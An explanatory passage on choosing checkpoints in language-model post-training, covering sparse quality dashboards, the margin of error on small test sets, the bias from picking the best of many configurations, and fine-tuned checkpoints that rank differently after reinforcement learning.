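*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report on post-training the DeepSeek-V4 models, describes a dashboard that updated every 500 steps. The dashboard included a score for Python code on 200 held-out problems, based on stray non-ASCII tokens, indentation errors, imports and basic validity. If the score kept falling, developers could pause training, inspect recent data or change the data mixture, but none of these responses was automatic. With checks 500 steps apart, a warning sign that appeared 100 steps before a failure could easily go unseen until after the failure.

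Verma's more explicit selection rule requires a checkpoint to outscore the starting model on a test of at least 500 questions, with the same evaluation code and limits set before the run. Verma adopted the larger test after a checkpoint scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions but 55.6% on 500. With 36 questions, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points, wider than most gaps between neighbouring checkpoints.

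Picking the best of many candidates also tends to overstate its score. If a team compares 16 equally good configurations, the number Tang tried, and their measured scores vary independently, the highest score will on average be about 1.8 standard errors above the true value. The team can correct for this by choosing a configuration on one set of prompts and reporting its results on another.

*Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* found that choosing the checkpoint with the lowest training loss, which requires no text generation, did no better than taking the last checkpoint. In every run that declined, the lowest loss came at or after the start of the decline. Those models were not trained on preferences, but the result agrees with the DPO experiments in which early stopping on loss missed the best checkpoint.

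Even a direct test of ability can lead a team to choose the wrong checkpoint if more training follows. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* reports that the fine-tuned checkpoint that solved the most problems on the first attempt gave the worst results after reinforcement learning. Starting from a checkpoint with 1.9 epochs of fine-tuning instead of 5.8 raised the share of problems solved within ten attempts by 9 percentage points, to 64.3%. A team that plans another training stage should keep several checkpoints and test each with a short run of that stage before choosing one.
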